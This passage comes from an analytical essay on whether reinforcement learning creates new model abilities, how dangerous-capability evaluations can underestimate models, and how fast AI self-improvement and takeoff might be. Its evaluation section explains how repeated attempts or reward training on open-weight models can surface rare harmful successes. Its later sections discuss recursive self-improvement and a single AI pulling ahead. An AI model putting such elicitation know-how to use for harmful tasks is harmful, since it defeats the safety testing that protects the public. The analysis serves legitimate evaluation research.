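| Moving the digit only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| Both, plus 100 combinations | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| Both, plus 300 combinations | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

In the second row, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly but never solved a test problem in 64 attempts. Two of them learned nothing from reinforcement learning because no attempt earned a reward. Gemma improved because it had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once, which gave the training something to reinforce. Whether a model seems able to learn a skill can therefore depend on a little luck at the start.

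*Select and Improve* (2026) likewise reports that reinforcement learning enabled a model to handle longer chains only if the model had first seen some shorter ones. Similar training helps with ordinary mathematics. *Composition-RL* (2026) describes joining pairs of problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first. A model with 4 billion weights trained on such pairs reached 69.4% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

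*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) describes a model that learns rules for shortening strings, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". It can then reduce "bae" to "bc" and then to "a". During reinforcement learning, the model began combining these steps, going directly from "bae" to "a", and it reused such shortcuts in later problems. On the two hardest levels, the base model had failed every problem in 1,024 attempts, while the trained model could solve such problems within 16 attempts.

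The experiment was repeated with a pretrained language model, Qwen3-4B, which had to simplify logic circuits. There were four levels of difficulty, with 40 circuits at each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of them within 16 attempts, always using at least one valid shortcut. Before reinforcement learning, it had rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts.

These problems were hard mainly because the researchers let the model write too little to fit the ordinary small steps. The model had solved 39 of 40 circuits where those steps did fit, so with more room it might have solved many of the others without shortcuts. Training gave it a more compact method, as chess players learn to treat several pieces as one chunk.

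*RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) offers stronger evidence of a new ability, and a reason to train for longer. Sun and colleagues invented a small programming language for puzzles about sorting robots by the colors on their tapes. Qwen3-4B solved none of the test puzzles in 128 attempts. Rewarding only correct programs taught it nothing, since it never wrote one. Sun and colleagues therefore gave partial credit at first for each test case a program passed, then switched to rewarding only complete success. For about 450 training steps, fewer than 1% of the model's programs were fully correct. Then its success rate rose sharply, and by the end it solved the entire set.

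Anyone who had stopped that run at step 400 would have concluded that the model couldn't learn the task. But the test puzzles were the same type as the training puzzles. In other tests, the trained models handled harder versions of familiar problems and new combinations, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) reports the same weakness in mathematics, with accuracy near zero in most cases that needed a new strategy.

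### Whether the 2026 studies have shifted the balance

The newer studies are strong evidence that reinforcement learning can do more than sharpen abilities a model already has. They also support a fairly specific account of when it does more, which Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) had proposed in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*. The researchers pretrained small models on arithmetic problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning never raised pass@128 on problems of that length, which the models could already solve given many attempts. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could only occasionally solve, raised pass@128 on longer problems by up to 42%. Training on much longer problems didn't have this effect, presumably because the models hardly ever earned a reward.

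Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could do. Reinforcement learning could extend the model's arithmetic to a type of story problem that made up 1% of the pretraining data, but not to one that made up 0.1% or less.

Ordinary training still seems to do little to widen the range of familiar mathematics problems a model can solve. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that it changed pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, by an average of −0.5 points across five models. The common training method rewards attempts that score above the average for the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it fails every time. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues added 20 solutions that a stronger model had written for problems at the edge of what the trained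 model could solve. Pass@256 then ended 9.8 points above the base models. This gain is partly distillation, because the added solutions came from a stronger model.

The evidence from chess is also mixed. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, trained chess models with up to 1 billion weights. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favored. On hard ones, it sometimes promoted correct moves that had a probability below 5%, but it also reinforced wrong moves. Some of the promoted moves were already within reach, since a model that gives a move a 4% probability will play it at least once in 100 attempts about 98% of the time. How well a model predicted human games before reinforcement learning was also strongly correlated with how well it solved puzzles afterward.

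Studies of the networks' internal activity disagree. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning changed which answers a model gave but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features related to reasoning that were close to zero early in training and clearly active by the end.

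Most of this evidence comes from models with at most about 30 billion weights, and the clearest results come from artificial tasks. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading closed models because the companies don't release the base versions. Those models have also had far more reinforcement learning, so these smaller experiments may understate what it adds.

### What a little training, a tool or a prompt can add

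If pretraining has already supplied the knowledge, a small amount of further training might be enough to make a model use it. In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 817 mathematics problems with detailed solutions. It scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, an easier benchmark. An earlier model trained on about 100 times as many examples scored 6.5% and 59.2%. Ye and colleagues argue that the necessary mathematics was already in the weights, and that the examples showed the model how to apply it at length.

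Their explanation is plausible, since 817 solutions can't contain much mathematics. But a few hundred examples might also be enough to teach a model new habits, such as checking each result and trying another approach after getting stuck. The 817 problems were also unusually informative, because Ye and colleagues selected them from tens of millions and left out those that strong models solved too often. The result is good evidence that the model didn't lack mathematical facts, but weaker evidence that it already knew how to reason with them.

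Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated how much more pretraining compute would match the improvement from prompting methods, tools and other techniques applied after pretraining. If a tool raises a model's score as much as training it with five times the compute would, the tool's *compute-equivalent gain* is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain above 5, and some had a gain above 20. Light additional training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

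These figures are three years old, and a technique's gain depends heavily on the task. A calculator helps with accounting but does little for history. A search tool can help enormously with obscure facts. In Li's tests, recall of such facts rose by about 16 points with each tenfold increase in the number of weights, so a search tool that added 32 points would match the gain from making the model 100 times as large. Gains from different techniques can't simply be multiplied, because two techniques may fix the same errors.

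### What evaluators should do differently

The more an ability depends on stored knowledge, the easier it is to measure. A large set of questions can cover most of the relevant facts, and a little training can overcome refusals and badly formatted answers, just as it brings back much of the knowledge that unlearning had hidden. Evaluators should still let the model think before it answers, because models often need to think to recall what they know.

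Light training can also teach the model the facts an evaluator wants to test. The evaluator can avoid this by training on half of the facts and testing on the other half, after making sure neither half implies the other. If the score on the untrained half rises from 30% to 70%, the model must have had most of that knowledge before the training.

If the ability depends mainly on general reasoning, a fixed set of questions reveals much less. The evaluator has to vary how long the model thinks, which tools it has and which documents it can read. Testing three thinking times, with and without tools and with and without documents, already takes 12 conditions. If the score is still rising at the longest thinking time, the evaluator hasn't found the model's limit.

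Testing the parts of a task separately can help show what a model lacks, but it can also overlook abilities. Some of Qu's models had seen the adding operation only in combination with other operations. They failed almost every test of that operation alone, yet sometimes used it correctly in complete solutions. A model that fails a test on one step of a dangerous procedure may therefore still be able to perform that step as part of the whole procedure.

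Repeated failure is also weaker evidence than it seems that a model lacks an ability. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts will fail 100 times in a row about 90% of the time, but a user who can make 10,000 attempts and recognize a success will almost certainly get one. If the developer publishes the weights, that user can also train the model by rewarding the rare successes until they become common. Testers of open-weight models therefore need to try reinforcement learning themselves, preferably rewarding partial success and training for longer than seems worthwhile.

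Results can go out of date even if the model's weights don't change. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of completing a harmful task, and an attacker can afford 10 attempts. The chance of at least one success is about 10%. If the price of running the model falls by a factor of ten, the same budget buys 100 attempts and the chance rises to 63%. A new search tool, or a program that lets the model test its own work, could quickly have a similar effect.

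*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic research on AI abilities, criticizes papers that claim a model can or can't do something without describing the test. Such a claim applies only to one testing setup. The audit cites an observation by Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, that models often fail without tools and succeed with a better setup. A useful report would therefore state the number of attempts, the thinking time, the tools and the cost, so that readers can judge when the result no longer applies. Developers usually plan new tests around new models, but for abilities that depend on reasoning, a large drop in price or a much better tool is just as good a reason to test again.

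## What each answer implies for the speed of AI progress

AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. If that work depends mostly on reasoning, each better reasoner should help build the next one sooner. If it depends mostly on knowledge that nobody has yet, progress can go only as fast as experiments and experience supply that knowledge. Researchers use the term *takeoff* for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and they were arguing about its speed long before language models existed.

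### The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated takeoff in a series of blog posts in 2008 and again in person in 2011. Both expected machine intelligence to make the economy grow much faster. Yudkowsky thought a single AI would probably pull far ahead of everyone else within weeks or even hours by improving itself, a scenario he called "FOOM". Hanson expected AIs, their owners and the surrounding economy to speed up together.

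Hanson's case had roughly four steps:

1. Lenat built Eurisko, which Yudkowsky himself considered perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI so far. Lenat concluded from it that AIs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. More content would help them much more than a better *architecture*, the basic design of the system.
2. Useful content consists of a great many small pieces, and powerful insights about architecture are rare.
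3. A project with a clever new design therefore can't suddenly leap ahead, because it still lacks most of the content.
4. As the field matures, developers will settle on similar designs, which will let them share or sell content and improvements. Whatever one project gains will soon spread.

Yudkowsky disagreed with nearly all of this:

1. A better way of producing knowledge matters more than any stock of it. Humans overtook species that had been around for millions of years longer because human brains work differently.
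2. Perhaps ten insights, or even one or two, separated the AI of the time from human-level AI.
3. The right program wouldn't need much hardware. Yudkowsky's rough guess was that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a human's.
4. AIs would have trouble sharing what they had learned, so one system's improvements would stay with that system.

| | Hanson | Yudkowsky | What happened |
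|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc | Promising | Hopeless | Language models overtook it |
| Human knowledge | Essential | Mostly dispensable | Essential for language models, unnecessary in Go |
| Designs and improvements | Will converge and spread | Will stay separate | Mostly converged and spread |
| Computing power | Very important | Secondary | Very important |
| Insights needed | Many small ones | A few big ones | Unclear |

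Hanson's clearest mistake was about Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense. Hanson expected that if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge. He also thought that AIs that could use Cyc should be feasible well before AIs that could use ordinary human writing. A commenter asked whether the alternative was an AI that skipped Cyc and went straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web, which is roughly what happened. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Cyc might have too little content, or content of the wrong kind or format.

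This mistake affects Hanson's argument about takeoff more than it first seems to, because the argument requires content to be slow to acquire as well as important. Language models do depend heavily on content, but pretraining takes only months to absorb a large share of what people have written. The need for content that is already written down therefore does little to slow AI progress.

Yudkowsky claimed a win of his own in 2017, when AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human Go knowledge without using any of it. Hanson replied that his view had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without much content. More general systems have relied far more on human data. Even DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II started from human games, and language models start from human text. Yudkowsky also described a position that Hanson's side might retreat to, which is that the real world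 may contain many facts that are hard to learn however fast an AI thinks, unlike Go, where a program can generate its own experience. Progress would then be limited by content that nobody has recorded yet. This version of Hanson's view has held up better than the original.

Hanson's predictions about sharing have held up better. Most developers have settled on the transformer, and an improvement to it can help with speech and images as well as text. Sharing learned content is harder. Developers can average the weights of two models that started from the same training run, but otherwise they usually have to train one model on the other's output. Secrecy now seems to be a bigger obstacle to sharing than incompatible designs.

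He was also closer on computing power. From 2012 to 2020, the computation used in the largest training runs doubled about every six months, and this growth was nearly always important to AI's improvement. Yudkowsky's defenders can reply that if someone had sent the transformer's design back to 2008, AI would have advanced quickly even on the computers of the time. That may be true, but those computers could hardly have trained anything like today's models.

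It is hard to judge whether AI progress has come from a few large insights or many small ones, because people can describe the same history either way. The transformer is a simple idea that works in many fields, which seems to fit Yudkowsky's view. Sam Altman described GPT-4 as the result of a hundred small improvements, which seems to fit Hanson's. Yudkowsky later said that models like GPT-3 had generalized even more broadly, with simpler designs, than he had argued they would, but he hadn't clearly predicted this in the debate.

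Overall, Hanson's predictions were probably somewhat better. But nearly all the evidence so far comes from a period when people did the research, while the debate was about what happens once AI does it.

### How much each improvement helps with the next

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, restated the question in terms of returns on investment. He asked how much further improvement becomes possible when an AI uses its intelligence to improve AI. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the reaction depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. Such a reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1.

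He described three cases:

- In a *fizzle*, k is well below 1. Suppose improvement grows only with the logarithm of the work invested. In base 2, an AI that invests 1,024 units of work gains 10. Adding those 10 to the investment raises the gain only to about 10.014.
- In a *combustion*, k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy. AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who hadn't confirmed it.
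- In an *explosion*, k is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, so one system can improve itself many times before anyone else catches up.

The reactor also shows why the delay matters. Its k was 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes. The count grew that slowly only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged late. If all had emerged at once with the same k, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

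The same is true of research. If each round of improvement makes an AI 10% better, it takes about 7.3 rounds to become twice as good. That takes about a week if each round takes a day, but about 22 months if each round has to wait for a three-month training run. Two people could agree on how much each improvement helps and still disagree widely about the speed of takeoff, because one expects thinking to be enough and the other expects to wait for experiments. Even in Yudkowsky's example of an explosion, the AI has to order proteins from laboratories, some of which take three days to deliver.

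### Sotala's argument from human expertise

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala used research on human experts to ask how quickly an AI could become superhuman. Sotala was responding partly to the argument that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. For example, small errors in a weather forecast grow from day to day, so forecasting further ahead takes rapidly increasing amounts of data and computation.

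Sotala divides expertise into two parts. *Mental representations* are learned patterns that let an expert see what matters and what to expect, much like the chunks chess masters use. *Mental simulation* is imagining how a situation will develop. A firefighter planning a rescue recognizes the kind of fire he is facing, and might then imagine attaching a harness in a certain place to judge whether it would hurt the person.

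People's mental simulations are small, with around three causes and six steps, according to research that Sotala cites, but they can still be useful. One professor predicted fairly accurately how Poland's economy would respond to the end of socialism using only inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange. His main error was expecting unemployment to rise faster than it did, because he hadn't accounted for the government's reluctance to close unproductive plants. An AI could include many more causes and correct its simulation whenever it went wrong.

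Sotala's best evidence that better thinking improves predictions comes from a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted events 300 days away more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days away. Most superforecasters weren't experts on the questions. Prediction has limits, but ordinary forecasters were evidently well short of them.

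An AI would also need to acquire good representations, and Sotala doubts that this always requires slow interaction with the world. Chess players improve by studying grandmaster games. They guess the next move, compare it with the grandmaster's, and try to work out what they missed. An AI could do the same with recorded conversations, scientific papers and computer code. This part of his argument has held up, since language models learn in almost exactly this way, by predicting the next token.

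Sotala concluded that neither simulation nor representations set a useful minimum on how long it would take an AI to become superhuman, and that days or weeks remained plausible. The abstract of his revised version leaves that claim out. The claim is fairly weak, because failing to find a minimum doesn't show that there isn't one, but it counts against confidence that a fast takeoff is impossible.

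Records also can't answer every question. If doctors gave a drug mostly to their sickest patients, the records might show that patients who took it died more often, even if it helped them. An AI could guess the reason, but someone would probably have to run a trial to check. Sotala accepted that fields such as physics would need new experiments, but he thought an AI might first become powerful through fields that hardly need them, such as mathematics and software security.

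### Two ways an AI could improve itself

Cotton-Barratt's distinction between crystallized and fluid intelligence leads to two different loops of self-improvement.

In the *knowledge production loop*, an AI has ideas or takes actions, observes the results, and adds what it learns to its stored knowledge. It then performs better and can produce better knowledge in the next round. AlphaGo did this by playing against itself. In early 2025 Cotton-Barratt thought language models were on the borderline of completing the loop, because most real problems offer too many possibilities and too little clear feedback. The mathematical proofs of late 2026 suggest they can now complete it in at least mathematics, where a program can check the results.

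In the *fluid intelligence enhancement loop*, an AI improves the procedures that direct its thinking to get more out of the same knowledge. For example, it might invent a better way to decide which of its ideas to pursue, then use that method to find an even better one. Cotton-Barratt expected this loop to make progress more explosive. But he thought it would usually depend on many rounds of knowledge production, since an AI has to learn a lot about what works before it finds a fundamentally better way to think.

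Hanson's view fits a world in which most progress comes from the knowledge loop, with many AIs and people contributing to it. Yudkowsky's view requires the second loop to run quickly inside one system. Cotton-Barratt thought the knowledge loop alone might transform the world, without any AI that reasons far better than people. A slow takeoff in his terms could therefore still bring very large changes.

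### When more reasoning stops helping

A simple model shows how much the speed of AI progress depends on whether reasoning can replace experiments. Let K be the supply of new knowledge from experiments and R the supply of reasoning, both starting at 1. Suppose R then grows while K stays at 1.

- If the two are *substitutes*, progress = (K + R) / 2. More reasoning can make up for a lack of experiments.
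- If they are *complements*, progress = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/R). Each needs the other.
- An intermediate case is progress = √(K × R).

| R (with K = 1) | Substitutes | Intermediate | Complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 10 | 1.98 |

In the complements case, progress never quite reaches 2, however good the reasoning becomes. As reasoning improves, adding knowledge also becomes more useful than improving reasoning further. At R = 10, another 10% of reasoning raises progress by less than 1%, while 10% more knowledge from experiments raises it by 9%. Progress has no ceiling in the intermediate case, so showing that research needs experiments isn't enough to show that progress will hit a ceiling.

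Thomas Kwa describes a similar limit in his analysis of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, though he notes that others at METR, an organization that tests AI systems, disagree with his modeling. Suppose a researcher spends half of her day writing code and half on other work, and each project needs both in equal amounts. If AI writes all the code instantly, she can spend the whole day on the other work, but she still finishes only twice as many projects.

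In AI research, the results of training runs are the most obvious example of accumulated knowledge. A researcher can spend an afternoon listing a hundred ways to improve pretraining, but finding out which ones work in a large model takes a lot of computation. Biologists have to wait for cells to grow, and medical researchers may have to follow patients for years. Companies also learn from their customers, who won't necessarily try a product sooner because an AI designed it faster.

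Simulation lets an AI work out some of this knowledge for itself. In chess it can work out all of it, because the rules determine every result. AI researchers often use small training runs as a cheaper substitute for large ones, although some methods work only at one scale. Suppose simulation could replace 90% of experiment time, and the other 10% still required the real world. If simulation were ten times as fast as the experiments it replaced, the research would go 5.3 times as fast, and even instant simulation would make it only ten times as fast.

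Choosing experiments better is another way around the limit. Suppose a laboratory has 16 ideas, only one of which works, and tests them one at a time until it finds the one that works. In random order this takes 8.5 tests on average. A researcher with perfect judgment needs only one test, but choosing better can't reduce the number any further or make that test faster.

In the two-input model, an AI that learned twice as much from the same experiments would in effect raise K from 1 to 2. If the inputs are complements, this raises the ceiling from 2 to 4. But an AI that already picks mostly good experiments has less room to improve, and choosing well among affordable experiments may be easier than choosing a very expensive training run that nobody will repeat.

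*From AGI to ASI*, a 2026 paper by Google DeepMind researchers, makes a different argument for fast progress. Its central argument, as reported in 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), is that growing computing power could produce superintelligence even if no single AI ever got smarter than a person. A thousand human-level AIs that multiplied tenfold each year would number 100 million after five years. The paper also lists six obstacles. In the model above, the extra AIs raise R by a factor of 100,000. Whether they transform research or barely double its pace depends on whether they can also get more experiments done.

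### Evidence from inside the companies

In late 2026 two leading companies seemed to give opposite answers about how much AI was speeding up their research. *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its newest model, reports that AI had not significantly accelerated AI research and development end to end, although it was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

We can't infer much about the speed of progress from partial automation alone. If AI took over 20% of the work completely and people did the rest as fast as before, output could rise to at most 1.25 times its old level. If AI also halved the time people spent on the rest, output could rise to 2.5 times. The end-to-end finding is more informative because it concerns the whole process.

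METR reached a very different conclusion about Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

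The main measurement used an index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That lower figure might mean that the index scores for Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or that Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

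METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it called this very uncertain. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from increasing over the next year.

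If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in the pace of progress, it raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level, which both versions of the two-input model can produce. If the inputs are complements, reaching 1.8 takes nine times as much reasoning, and most of the possible gain has already been made. If they are substitutes, it takes only 2.6 times as much, and the gain has no ceiling. Doubling the reasoning again would raise the pace to 1.9 in the first case and 3.1 in the second. We could therefore learn much more from another year of measurements than from the current estimate, as long as the supply of experiments doesn't change too much.

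METR's failure to find a bottleneck supports the case for faster progress, but outsiders can't check that finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. If that is right, it supports Hanson's view that improvements would work in other companies' systems. It also gives each company a reason to keep its improvements secret, which makes the local advantage Yudkowsky expected more likely, though for a different reason than his.

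The estimate surprised many people who follow the field closely. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that he had expected roughly this result, but that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI, may be less than a year away by what Mowshowitz calls a naive extrapolation. Extrapolating is risky here because growth that is about to level off can look much like growth that will continue.

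In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97 by METR's calculation. So the company's statement was literally true of that indicator, but misleading.

It's hard to say why Google and Anthropic look so different. The companies may measure different things, or Anthropic may have reorganized its research around AI sooner.

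The companies' public statements call for some caution, because they have a financial reason to emphasize self-improvement. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, called self-improvement a key part of the case for investing in AI and admitted that current revenue can't justify the spending. Companies may also have reasons to downplay it, since rapid self-improvement would invite regulation.

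### Faster research and a faster world

METR's estimate and most benchmarks cover tasks with clear answers. These are also the tasks on which AI can most easily practice and check its own work, so progress on them could speed up while progress on messier problems doesn't. Lorica similarly says it's unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex real-world work.

Even if AI improves quickly at messier problems too, its effects will depend partly on how quickly people and organizations change. A hospital that gets a much better diagnostic system still has to decide who is responsible for its mistakes, retrain its staff and find out which patients it fails on. The hospital can learn some of this only by using the system.

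Delays like these are probably much shorter at AI companies. An AI company can use a new model on the day it finishes training, has staff who are unusually willing to change how they work, and can measure many of the results automatically. AI research could therefore speed up well before most of the economy does. The companies would still need chips, electricity and money from that slower economy. How much this would hold them back depends on how well improved software can substitute for additional hardware.
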